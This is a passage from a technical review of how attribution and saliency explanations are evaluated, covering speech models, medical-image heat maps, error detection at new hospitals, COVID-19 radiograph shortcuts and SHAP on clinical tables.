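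The nine runs form 36 pairs. For each pair, the researchers took the top 20% of scores in each map and calculated what share the two maps had in common. One second of sound has 16,000 waveform values, so the top 20% contains 3,200. Two random maps would share about a fifth of these, or 640, so the chance level is 0.2.

Integrated Gradients was usually the most consistent method, but its agreement was below 0.5 on most tasks. Its best median was about 0.7, for gender with internal frames, and agreement varied widely between pairs. LIME's agreement was often barely above chance, probably in part because its masks are random.

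Part of Integrated Gradients' lead may come from the recording rather than the model. The method multiplies a gradient by the difference between the input and silence, and this difference was the same in all nine runs. Suppose 40% of the values in a recording differ from silence, and two runs give them gradients with random signs. In each run, half of these values get a positive score and fill the top 20%. The two maps then share half of their top-scoring values, even though the signs in one run are unrelated to those in the other. Shen and colleagues estimated chance agreement by shuffling the scores, which doesn't account for this effect. Maps from networks with random weights would be a stricter comparison.

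Averaging the scores within each word didn't help much, and agreement on the commands never exceeded 0.6. Masking whole words worked far better for the commands, though less well for the location than for the action and object. In a five-word command, the top 20% is a single word, so agreement only required the same word to rank highest in each run.

Masking a word works when averaging the scores within it doesn't, perhaps because a model can recognise the word from just part of it. If a model can recognise "bedroom" from either syllable, silencing one syllable changes nothing, so each scores 0 and so does their average, whereas silencing the whole word removes the location.

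For gender and speaker identity, even masking whole words didn't give consistently reliable results. Shen and colleagues suggest that the models use redundant cues spread over the whole recording. For example, two runs might both rely entirely on pitch and give nearly equal weight to each of 100 frames. Tiny differences would then decide which 20 frames rank highest, and the overlap would be close to 0.2 even though both runs use the same cue. A map over time is a poor way to show a cue that is always present. Scores for frequencies, loudness or pitch might agree better, but the study measured agreement only over time. Redundancy doesn't explain why gender had the highest median, unless the shared input raised it.

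### Equally accurate runs can behave differently

Shen and colleagues state openly that the measure assumes runs that start from the same pretrained model and reach the same high accuracy use comparable features. If one run relies on the vowel in "heat" and another on the final consonant, faithful maps of the two runs should differ, so low agreement would not be evidence against the method.

The runs were at least 99% accurate and gave nearly identical answers overall. But on the recordings that at least one run got wrong, their agreement was only 0.36 for gender and 0.52 to 0.68 for the other tasks, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. This shows that the runs weren't interchangeable, but it is weak evidence about which cues they used. Selecting recordings with an error guarantees some disagreement. With two equally common answers, agreement would be 0.56 even if only one of the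 nine runs got each recording wrong. There were also few such recordings. At 99.9% accuracy on about 2,400 gender recordings, each run made two or three errors.

Better evidence comes from Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They trained a speech recogniser six times from identical weights, using a different seed each time. On new recordings of the kind used in training, the runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that had done best on the familiar kind of recording did worst. The differences mostly shrank when the recogniser was trained on a larger and more varied set of speech. They didn't examine which cues the runs used, but their results show that an ordinary accuracy test can miss large differences between runs.

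One could test whether the maps follow these differences. If run A's map is better than run B's at identifying the sounds that change run A's prediction, the maps disagree because the models differ. If both maps do equally well, the disagreement is probably noise. Shen and colleagues leave the question of faithfulness to later work.

High agreement can be misleading too. Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *AGRI-Fidelity*, studied models that detect disease from the sounds of poultry, and they warn that several models may all rely on the hum of a ventilation system. Their method marks the cells of the spectrogram that four models' maps have in common, shifts each map by a random time and counts the shared cells again. It then computes

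(shared cells after shifting + 1) / (shared cells before shifting + 1)

Suppose all four maps mark a hum at 20 frequencies in all 100 columns of a spectrogram. Shifting changes nothing, so the ratio is 1 and the method rejects the hum. If the maps instead mark a cough at 20 frequencies in the same five columns, almost no cells still coincide after shifting, and the ratio is about 0.01. However, the method would wrongly accept a brief click that occurs only in recordings of sick birds and reject a real symptom that lasts throughout a recording, such as constant hoarseness.

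### Removing sound

Faithfulness tests for speech models usually replace the highlighted sound with silence or noise. Like masking part of an image, this can give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?* (2025) replaces the highest-scoring moments with noise in one test and the lowest-scoring moments in another.

Some languages require a translator to choose between a masculine and a feminine form for the speaker. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) uses masking to look for the sounds that lead speech translation models to choose one form over the other. Masking between 1% and 20% of the most important parts of the spectrogram reversed the choice in 37% to 47% of examples. The marked sounds therefore matter, but the choice stayed the same in more than half the examples, perhaps because the rest of the recording still contained enough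 evidence.

Scores from removal tests are hard to compare between models. One common measure is the share of recordings for which a model becomes more confident when it receives only the highlighted sound. For plain gradients, *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* reports 0% on a model that classifies 50 types of everyday sound. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Explainability Methods in Parkinson's Detection from Speech* (Mancini, Paissan and colleagues, 2024) reports 75% for the same method on a model that distinguishes people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people. Plain gradients are unlikely to be that much more faithful on the second model. The models and recordings differ, and a model with only two possible answers may easily become more confident on an altered recording.

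Removing the sound highlighted by Mancini and colleagues' maps lowered the model's output by only 0.013, even with the best of their six methods. They still conclude that the maps are faithful, and attribute the small drop to the model's small output values. The drop could also be small because other parts of the recording carry the same information, which would make the highlighted sound sufficient for the prediction but not necessary. The study doesn't include random masks, so we can't tell how much of the result depends on the maps.

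### Sounds with a known answer

*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by using tasks where the position of the evidence is known. The models had to detect the word "little", recognise speech, music or dogs, or count the kicks in a sequence of drum sounds. The team divided each recording into 100-millisecond segments, made 3,000 copies with random groups of segments masked, and fitted a simpler model to the results, much as LIME does. They calculated the AUROC, which here is the probability that a segment inside the event scores higher than one outside it.

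For "little", every method scored close to a perfect 1. A random forest, which can represent interactions between segments, did better than linear models on every task. Noise was the better fill for the drums, while silence was better for speech, music and dogs. Bolaños and colleagues suggest that the best fill may depend on the model, because the same model was used for those three sounds. Anyone explaining a new speech model would therefore have to try both fills.

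The removal test gave a very different ranking. On the drums, it ranked a version of SHAP first, while scoring against the known positions ranked it last. The known positions seem more trustworthy here, because a model could hardly count kicks with 97% accuracy without using the sound there. They are still approximate, since a model may need just the start of a drum hit. When the team treated only the first quarter-second of each kick as relevant, the best method's AUROC rose to nearly 1 and the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

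They also planted a shortcut by adding coughs to every "happy" recording in a collection of emotional speech. The model's AUROC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943. They then took one recording with a cough and explained the predictions of two models for it, one trained with the added coughs and one trained without them. This comparison is useful because a map that marks the cough for both models would only show that coughs stand out.

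*What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?* also tests maps against a known answer, by checking whether they mark the fake stretches in partly faked recordings. The paper rightly calls these stretches a coarse ground truth, because a detector might instead use the abrupt join between real and fake speech.

### What listeners can judge

People can also listen to explanations and choose the ones they prefer, as they did in the user study for *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*. These preferences are poor evidence of faithfulness, because a listener who hears a dog in an explanation still can't tell whether the classifier used the bark or the rain behind it.

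Making explanations more pleasant to hear can make them less faithful. An optional second stage of training improves sound quality, with no substantial loss of faithfulness according to the paper. But at the strongest setting, the share of recordings for which the highlighted sound increased the classifier's confidence fell from 36% to 23%. The share stayed at 36% with a weak setting and a different kind of spectrogram.

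Ranjan and colleagues tested LEAF-X without listeners. They describe their scores for faithfulness, position in time and stability as proxies that don't prove human trust. The stability score compares maps of the same recording before and after a small change, such as mild noise, so it doesn't show whether a second training run would give the same map.

### Detecting disease from speech

Explanations of medical speech models are harder to check than those of image models, because an expert can outline a tumour on a scan but can't mark the part of a recording that shows Parkinson's disease. Plantinga, Sattari and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Speech Tasks in Human Expert and Machine Detection*, asked seven specialists to judge 64 short recordings and choose a main reason for each decision. The specialists chose voice quality 95% of the time for recordings of a sustained vowel. For descriptions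 of a picture, they chose voice quality in 56% of cases, speech rhythm and melody in 27%, and language in 17%. These reasons describe a whole recording and don't correspond to a highlighted region on a saliency map.

A model based on Whisper did about as well as the specialists. It scored slightly higher on recordings they had judged by rhythm and melody (87.4 against 83.4), and Plantinga and colleagues suggest that it may use these cues more reliably. However, the difference is within the margin of error, and a model and a clinician can be right about the same recordings for different reasons.

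Researchers may take the map as medical evidence when they have no expert's outline to compare it with. *Interpretable Early Detection of Parkinson's Disease through Speech Analysis* (2025) treats the highest-scoring tenth of the segments as key to detection and links them to consonants and vowels that the disease impairs. The recordings came from 28 patients and 37 healthy people, aged 19 to 80. If the healthy speakers were younger on average, the model could have learned signs of age from the same consonants. Mancini and colleagues are more cautious. They found that their maps were mostly bright at high frequencies and hard for people to interpret, though they judged this themselves and did not run a study with clinicians.

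More basically, a model may not need the patient's speech at all. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) examined the Pitt corpus, a widely used collection of recordings in which people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe a picture. They trained wav2vec 2.0 on different parts of the recordings, before and after removing background noise and equalising the volume.

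| Sound used | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 97.2% | 82.0% |
| Participant's speech only | 90.3% | 77.4% |
| Silence only | 98.9% | 63.1% |

The silent parts alone were enough for an almost perfect result. This shows that the recording conditions reveal the diagnosis, but not that a model trained on speech uses them. Liu and colleagues came closer to showing that it does in another experiment, where they trained a model only on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewer's. The model still identified 83.1% of the diagnoses correctly. On a Mandarin collection, the same test gave 64.1%, and silence alone gave 57.3%.

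A heat map could easily fail to show this shortcut. Background noise is also present while the person speaks, so a bright patch over a hesitant word may mean that the model used either the hesitation or the noise.

In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) looked for the same problem in five other collections. The table gives their results with features from wav2vec 2.0. Missed cases and false alarms both lower the F1 score, and a perfect score is 1.

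| Collection | Task | Full recording | Silence only | Silence, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of speech muscles) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| UCLASS | Place of recording | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

Jouaiti and Ma write that silence frequently matched or exceeded the full recording across all the collections. In this table, that holds for TORGO and UCLASS but not for Parkinson's disease. On DAIC-WOZ, always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.66, so silence and the full recording both scored 0.74 partly because the model learned little from either. The tests were also small, since a fifth of the speakers is three people in TORGO and about seven in MDVR-KCL.

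Their most useful result about explanations comes from TORGO. Shapley values for a model that used 88 measurements of the voice ranked loudness highest, which could reflect the microphone's position, so the team equalised the volume. The model still scored 0.83, and its most important measurements now included variation in a resonance of the vocal tract, which seems a sensible sign of dysarthria. Yet a model trained on the silent parts of the equalised recordings scored 0.92. The Shapley values had identified one possible shortcut, but after the team removed it, the values looked reassuring even though the silent parts could still be used to predict who had the disorder.

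## Do heat maps on medical images mark disease and expose errors?

Researchers can check a heat map of a medical image against an expert's outline, such as a radiologist's drawing around a collapsed lung. Doctors would also like to use the map to catch mistakes. If a model reports pneumonia and the map marks the shoulder, they could ignore the prediction. Most studies have measured only how well maps match the outlines, and few have tested whether a map reveals that a particular prediction is wrong.

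### Comparing a map with an expert's outline

Two scores for localisation are common. The hit rate is the share of maps whose brightest point lies inside the expert's outline. Intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap. The researcher chooses a threshold, keeps the pixels that score above it, and computes

IoU = area shared by the kept pixels and the outline / total area covered by either

A perfect match gives 1 and no overlap gives 0.

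A map can do well on one score and badly on the other. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) show a map for fluid around the lungs that has an IoU of only 0.078 but counts as a hit because its brightest point is inside the outline. They recommend reporting both scores, because the hit rate better reflects whether the map directs attention to the right place, while IoU also depends on the exact borders.

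IoU also depends on the threshold. Suppose a lesion covers four cells of a grid. Map A gives one of these cells a score of 1, the other three 0.4, and the rest of the image 0. Map B gives a score of 1 to all four lesion cells, but also to four healthy cells.

| Threshold | IoU of map A | IoU of map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4/4 = 1 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 4/8 = 0.5 |

Map A wins at the lower threshold and map B at the higher one, though neither map has changed.

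*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) found such reversals in dermatology. Aksoy trained a network to tell melanoma from other skin lesions and compared seven attribution methods on 500 images. One method, XRAI, uses Integrated Gradients to rank whole regions of an image instead of single pixels. The table gives the average IoU for four of the methods, and the last column gives the area under the curve of IoU against threshold.

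| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Area from 0.05 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME ranks fourth of the seven at a threshold of 0.3 and first at 0.7. Aksoy recommends the area instead, because nobody has to pick a threshold. That is an improvement, but the area counts every threshold equally, which favours maps with only two values, as LIME's appear to be here. Saporta and colleagues reached similar conclusions with two different ways of setting the threshold, so the choice doesn't always matter this much.

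Lesion size also affects the score. In the same dermatology study, Grad-CAM's area was 0.046 for small lesions and 0.171 for large ones. Some of this difference would appear even if the maps marked pixels at random. A map that marks a random half of the image has an IoU of about 0.09 with a lesion that fills 10% of the image, and about 0.29 with one that fills 40%.

### Earlier benchmarks on chest radiographs

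Saporta and colleagues compared heat maps with radiologists on 668 test radiographs. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten findings. A separate group of radiologists drew their own outlines and marked the most representative point of each finding. The team tested seven attribution methods, and Grad-CAM on the convolutional network DenseNet-121 generally did best.

On average, Grad-CAM's IoU was 26.6% lower than the second group of radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. It did worst on lung lesions, with an IoU 76.2% lower. Small findings and those with long or irregular shapes were the hardest, as one might expect when a map of 14 × 14 cells covers a radiograph about 2,000 pixels wide. A model's accuracy is also a poor guide to the quality of its maps. For example, the network detected support devices such as tubes with an AUROC of 0.969, but the brightest point of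 the map lay on the device in only 35.7% of cases.

For consolidation and atelectasis (a partial collapse of lung tissue), however, Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference outlines better than the second group of radiologists did. The radiologists' outlines often differed from each other, and their highest average IoU for any finding was 0.72, so a score of 1 isn't a realistic target. The main comparison covers only findings that the network detected correctly, so it can't show whether the maps look different when the network is wrong.

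In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) added a baseline that many studies lack. They averaged all the experts' outlines from the training and validation images and used that average as the "map" for every new patient. It shows where the disease usually is and does not depend on the patient's radiograph.

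They scored each map by the area under its precision-recall curve, which also avoids choosing a threshold. A larger area is better. Precision is the share of the kept pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outline that they cover.

| Map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best of eight attribution methods | 0.224 | 0.519 |
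| Average outline | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients, the worst of the eight | 0.024 | 0.160 |

XRAI was the only attribution method that beat the average outline. The other seven showed a doctor where to look no better than a picture of where the disease usually appears. Arun and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to locate disease should train a network to do so. But that training requires outlines drawn by experts, and their cost is one reason researchers turned to heat maps.

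### A map in the right place may still be unfaithful

Arun and colleagues also scrambled the weights of their networks. A method passed if its maps for the scrambled network differed from the original maps more than different patients' maps differed from one another. XRAI had the best localisation but failed on both collections of radiographs. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation passed on both, although guided backpropagation had failed a similar test on photographs in 2018. Chest radiographs look much alike, so this may be an easier standard to meet.

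XRAI also gave the most similar maps when the team trained the same kind of network twice. The structural similarity of its maps was 0.643 for collapsed lungs and 0.836 for pneumonia, compared with 0.176 and 0.270 for SmoothGrad. A method that follows the visible regions of an image would tend to have all three properties, with maps that fit anatomical borders, stay the same from one training run to the next, and change little when random weights replace the trained ones. But XRAI depends on the network to some extent, because its maps located the disease better with trained weights than with random ones.

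Some of the other methods failed even this comparison. On the pneumonia radiographs, SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients located the disease better with random network weights than with trained ones. Ordinary Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did about equally well in both cases. Any success these maps had in locating pneumonia therefore didn't come from what the network had learned.

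Saliency maps can have poor repeatability on photographs of the retina as well as on radiographs. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compares networks that detect glaucoma in retinal photographs. For two of the architectures, maps from networks trained on different parts of the data usually had a median correlation between 0 and 0.25.

Saporta and colleagues explain why localisation can't settle whether a map is faithful. If a map misses the disease, the model may be relying on a hospital tag that the map correctly highlights. Or the model may be using the disease while the map highlights something else, in which case a hospital that trusted the map would reject a good model. A well-placed map is also ambiguous, because it may reflect what the model used or the method may simply favour structures that stand out. In the breast MRI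 study, for instance, several methods marked the same lesion but differed in how well they ranked the patches that mattered to the prediction.

Masking tests on medical images don't always support the maps that experts like. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* examines brain tumour scans and COVID-19 radiographs. It uses a form of insertion test, which restores information to a blurred image and tracks how the model's predictions improve. The paper describes the maps from Score-CAM, XRAI and Grad-CAM as focused and clinically interpretable, but random masks sometimes outscored established methods when the test measured class probability.

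### Looking for errors at a new hospital

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested whether heat maps reveal mistakes. They trained DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on radiographs from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in the United States. They then tested both models on 25,554 radiographs from the NIH, Stanford Hospital, and two hospitals in Hanoi that the study treats as one site. The test covered 12 findings, though the Stanford labels included only eight of them. Each model made 303,768 decisions about whether a finding was present.

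There were many errors to detect. Between 47% and 66% of the reported findings were false alarms, depending on the model and the site. The models also missed findings when used at a different site. For oedema (fluid in the lung tissue), the convolutional network's sensitivity fell from 42.4% at the NIH to 0.8% at Stanford. Its AUROC at Stanford was still 0.83, so it ranked the patients reasonably well, but the cut-off chosen at the NIH no longer suited the scores.

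Chapagai and colleagues first compared the maps with radiologists on 520 findings from Stanford. Grad-CAM's brightest point was inside the reference outline for 57.5% of the findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. Radiologists reached 88.8%. Results varied widely between findings, and the convolutional network's ranged from 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the NIH to 5.3% for thickening of the lining around the lungs in Hanoi. The heart is in roughly the same place in every radiograph, so a map that always marked the middle of the chest might do almost as well on enlarged hearts.

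An automatic check for errors can't use an expert's outline, because nobody has drawn one for a new patient. The team therefore had software outline the whole chest region and measured how strongly each map concentrated on it:

enrichment = share of the attribution inside the chest region / share of the image that the region covers

If the region covers half the image and contains 80% of the attribution, the enrichment is 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1. For the convolutional network, median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both false alarms and correct findings at all three sites. If maps exposed errors by marking irrelevant places, false alarms should have had lower enrichment than correct findings.

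In their main test, Chapagai and colleagues checked whether enrichment improves error detection based on the model's own confidence. They built an error detector from two measures of confidence: how far the model's score was from the cut-off, and how much the prediction changed when they mirrored the radiograph. They fitted the detector with and without enrichment on NIH patients, then tested it on other decisions. The table shows how much adding enrichment changed the AUROC for telling correct findings from false alarms.

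| Site | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | +0.0022 | +0.0002 |
| Stanford | -0.0087 | +0.0048 |
| Hanoi | -0.0233 | +0.0017 |

The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site, and the same limit holds for missed findings. Confidence helped, though it wasn't a strong signal either. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's reported findings were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence lowered that rate to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3%. At the NIH, keeping the half with the highest enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every finding.

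Adding enrichment hurt the detector most in Hanoi because the relation between enrichment and correctness was reversed there. Among NIH decisions with similar confidence, the convolutional network's decisions were slightly more often wrong when their maps were more concentrated, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, decisions with more concentrated maps were more often right. The relation reversed in the same way for LIME and SHAP maps, which suggests that the cause wasn't specific to Grad-CAM.

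Chapagai and colleagues think much of the reversal comes from the mix of findings at each hospital. To see how this could happen, suppose maps for enlarged hearts always have an enrichment of 1.8 and maps for lung lesions always have 1.4.

| Hospital | Reported enlarged hearts that are correct | Reported lung lesions that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 40% |

High enrichment is a sign of a wrong report at hospital A and of a correct one at hospital B. But enrichment is always the same for any one finding, so it can't help identify which reports are wrong. In the real data from the NIH and Hanoi, enrichment was likewise close to useless within single findings.

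Refitting the detector with labelled cases from each site didn't clearly improve its detection of false alarms, but it did improve its detection of missed findings, raising the AUROC by up to 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford. A concentrated map for a finding that the model did not report can be a sign of a near miss. The maps therefore help a little, but a hospital would first need its own labelled cases, which Chapagai and colleagues think are better used to adjust the model's cut-offs.

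These maps did depend on what the models had learned. When the team replaced each network's final layer with a random one, the average correlation between the new and old Grad-CAM maps was 0.030 for the convolutional network and -0.125 for the transformer. Passing this randomisation test therefore doesn't make a map useful for detecting errors. This makes sense for the convolutional network, because its map only spreads the evidence in the class score across the image, and mistaken evidence for pneumonia usually lies in the lungs too.

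### How much the result rules out

The study is a preprint and didn't test attribution methods designed for transformers. Enrichment is also a crude summary of a map. A map that marks the wrong lung, or a chest tube, can have the same enrichment as one that marks the disease, because all three lie inside the chest. A measure based on the right part of the chest for each finding might do better. No radiologists looked at the maps alongside the predictions, so the study doesn't show whether they would notice errors that enrichment misses.

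Another weakness is that the NIH labels come from the text of radiology reports and contain errors, so some of the "false alarms" were probably real findings. These errors could have contributed to the reversal, since the labels at Stanford and Hanoi came from panels of radiologists. But they can't explain why enrichment also failed to improve error detection at those two sites when the team fitted the detector there for reported findings.

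*CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* reports a somewhat more favourable result for a model that outlines lesions on MRI scans. Across 47 test patients, the share of attribution inside the lesion correlated at 0.405 with the accuracy of the model's outline, so diffuse maps tended to accompany poor outlines. But calculating that share requires the correct outline, which a doctor doesn't have for a new patient. Lesion size may also explain part of the correlation, since a large lesion contains more of the attribution by chance and is often easier to outline.

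### Shortcuts in COVID-19 radiographs

Maps have a better record of exposing faults that affect a whole model. Early in the pandemic, several teams reported that their networks detected COVID-19 accurately in chest radiographs. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee suspected that the training data made this too easy, so they trained networks in the same way to check. Their 408 positive radiographs came mostly from scientific publications and websites, and their negative ones came from the NIH collection. Any difference between the two sources, such as the style of a marker, could therefore predict the diagnosis.

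The first sign of a problem came when DeGrave and colleagues tested the networks on external data, radiographs from the Valencia region of Spain, and predictive performance fell by half. Simpler models had the same problem. It also persisted when the team counted as positive only those Spanish radiographs in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. These checks made a shortcut the most likely explanation, but they couldn't show what the shortcut was.

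The heat maps suggested which parts of the radiographs to investigate. Besides the lungs and the laterality markers, they highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. In one positive radiograph, the brightest areas were the bottom corners. The team thought that the highlighting along the edges and around the heart reflected differences in how patients stood and which side the radiograph was taken from.

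DeGrave and colleagues then trained a generative model to turn negative radiographs into convincing positive ones, and the reverse. As expected from the maps, it changed the markers and the brightness of the borders. It also changed the opacity of the lungs, a real sign of the disease. Generated images can show differences that have no clear location, but these are differences between the two collections, and a particular classifier may not use them. The classifiers did change their predictions for these images, but the lungs and the markers had often changed together, so we can't tell which change was responsible.

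Edits to single features were more conclusive. When the team swapped the markers between a positive and a negative radiograph, the log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Moving the shoulders in a negative radiograph up to its top corners, where they usually appeared in positive ones, raised the log odds by 6.57. Without the maps, the researchers might not have thought to test the shoulders.

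The maps also pointed to the danger that external testing can miss a shortcut because it works at the new hospital too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as reliably at other hospitals. If very ill patients everywhere are more often X-rayed in bed, a network that recognises this kind of image will do well on external data without detecting the disease. Good external results therefore don't rule out a shortcut, and only a test of the feature itself can show whether the network relies on it.

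A doctor who sees one map at a time would probably not have found these faults. In their department's account of the work (Allen School, University of Washington, 2021), Janizek says that such a model may appear to behave well on a few radiographs and that problems become clear only over many. DeGrave adds that clinicians probably used the COVID-19 models rarely or never.

Later researchers have searched for some shortcuts without heat maps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses models that each detect one property, such as an image's sharpness or contrast. If such a model can separate positive from negative radiographs, the collection contains that shortcut. The paper found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A heat map would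 be poorly suited to finding these shortcuts because differences in sharpness and contrast can extend over the whole image, leaving no single place to mark.

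## What do attributions show for patient records and physiological signals?

Many clinical risk models take in a table with one row per patient and one column for each laboratory value, diagnosis or vital sign. Doctors already understand the column names, so the explanation is usually a short list of variables with scores, most often SHAP values, instead of a heat map. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026) found that 56 of the studies it reviewed (29.5%) used explainability methods, most often SHAP. The reviews *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* and *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology* also report that SHAP is the most common method.

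### Why SHAP suits tables

SHAP scores are easy to read because they add up to the difference between a patient's risk and the average risk. In an example from *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), the average risk is 10% and a patient's is 15%. Age adds 2 percentage points, blood pressure adds 4, and current medications subtract 1. The guide warns that the "average" patient may not resemble anyone a doctor typically treats.

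SHAP is also fast and exact for tree-based models, which work best on tabular data. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) compared gradient boosted trees with neural networks and linear models on three medical datasets, and the trees were the most accurate on all three. A decision tree splits patients at a series of thresholds until each patient reaches a leaf, which holds a prediction. Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many small trees.

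TreeSHAP, the team's method, has to compute the tree's output when some variables are missing. It follows the patient's branch when a split uses a known variable, and otherwise averages the outputs of both branches, weighted by the number of training patients in each. Suppose a tree is trained on 100 patients. Eighty have normal blood pressure and a predicted risk of 5%. The other 20 have low blood pressure. Ten of them have normal lactate and a predicted risk of 10%, and ten have high lactate and a predicted risk of 50%. For a new patient with low blood pressure and high lactate, the outputs are as follows.

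| Known variables | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Blood pressure | 30% |
| Lactate | 14% |
| Both | 50% |

Blood pressure raises the output by 20 points if it is added first and by 36 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 28. Lactate's is 12, and the two values add up to the 40-point difference in output.

Lundberg and colleagues' model of death over 20 years had 79 variables, too many to evaluate every subset. But each leaf depends only on the variables along the path to it, and no path in that model had more than four splits. TreeSHAP therefore goes down each tree once, tracking what share of the subsets of each size would lead to each leaf. With T trees, L leaves per tree, M variables and a depth of D, this reduces the work from the order of T × L × M × 2^M to T × L × D². *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presents an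 early version of the algorithm, and *Linear TreeShap* (2022) presents a faster one.

TreeSHAP has no sampling noise, unlike LIME and Kernel SHAP. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time to reduce the noise to a low level on a kidney disease dataset with 333 variables.

### Two measurements that always agree

Even an exact calculation depends on how one fills in the missing variables. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with a model that receives two variables but uses only the first, on data where the two are always equal.

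Suppose that raised creatinine and a low kidney filtration rate always occur together, in half of all patients. A model ignores the filtration rate and predicts a risk of 30% if creatinine is raised and 10% if not. The average prediction is 20%, so the attributions for a patient with both signs must account for a difference of 10 percentage points. An attribution method can fill in a missing variable either independently, with values from all patients, or conditionally, with values from patients who match on the known variables.

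| Known variables | Output, independent filling | Output, conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% |
| Creatinine | 30% | 30% |
| Filtration rate | 20% | 30% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |

With independent filling, creatinine scores 10 and the filtration rate scores 0. With conditional filling, each scores 5, because a low filtration rate implies raised creatinine.

The independent version measures how the model's output would change if someone altered one entry and left the others alone, while the conditional version measures how much knowing that entry's value helps predict the output. Janzing and colleagues consider only the independent version correct, because a variable that the model ignores can't have influenced its output.

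Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years, using age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference from a survey of 25,535 Americans. Body mass index wasn't in the model, but it still received credit under conditional filling because it correlates with the other variables. That credit would be wrong in an audit of the model's calculation, but it could help someone check whether a model indirectly depends on a sensitive characteristic that its developers left out.

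The team also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than independent scores did, because they also gave credit to genes the model had not used. But for loan applicants, changing the variables with the highest independent scores lowered the model's predicted risk of default much more than changing those with the highest conditional scores.

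*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that conditional filling requires another model of how the variables are related, while independent filling creates out-of-distribution inputs, such as raised creatinine with a normal filtration rate in the kidney example.

TreeSHAP's branch averages are a third way to fill in values for missing features. If ten of the 80 patients with normal blood pressure in the earlier tree also have high lactate, the three methods give three different explanations of the same prediction, all of them correct.

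| Filling | Blood pressure | Lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Branch averages (TreeSHAP's default in 2019) | 28 | 12 |
| Independent | 22 | 18 |
| Conditional | 21.25 | 18.75 |

Branch averaging gives 0 to a variable that no tree splits on, so it would agree with independent filling in the kidney example. Sarpong and Commey note that TreeSHAP's branch-average and independent modes differ whenever variables are correlated. A study that reports only "SHAP values" therefore omits the mode, which readers need to know.

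### A score is not a cause of disease

None of these versions shows what would happen to the patient if a doctor changed the variable. In the survey model of Chen and colleagues, higher systolic blood pressure and a larger waist lowered the predicted risk of death. The scores describe the model correctly, but a clinician who read them as causes would conclude that high blood pressure protects people. A more likely explanation is that frail people often lose weight and blood pressure before they die, or that the model was compensating for the correlation with age.

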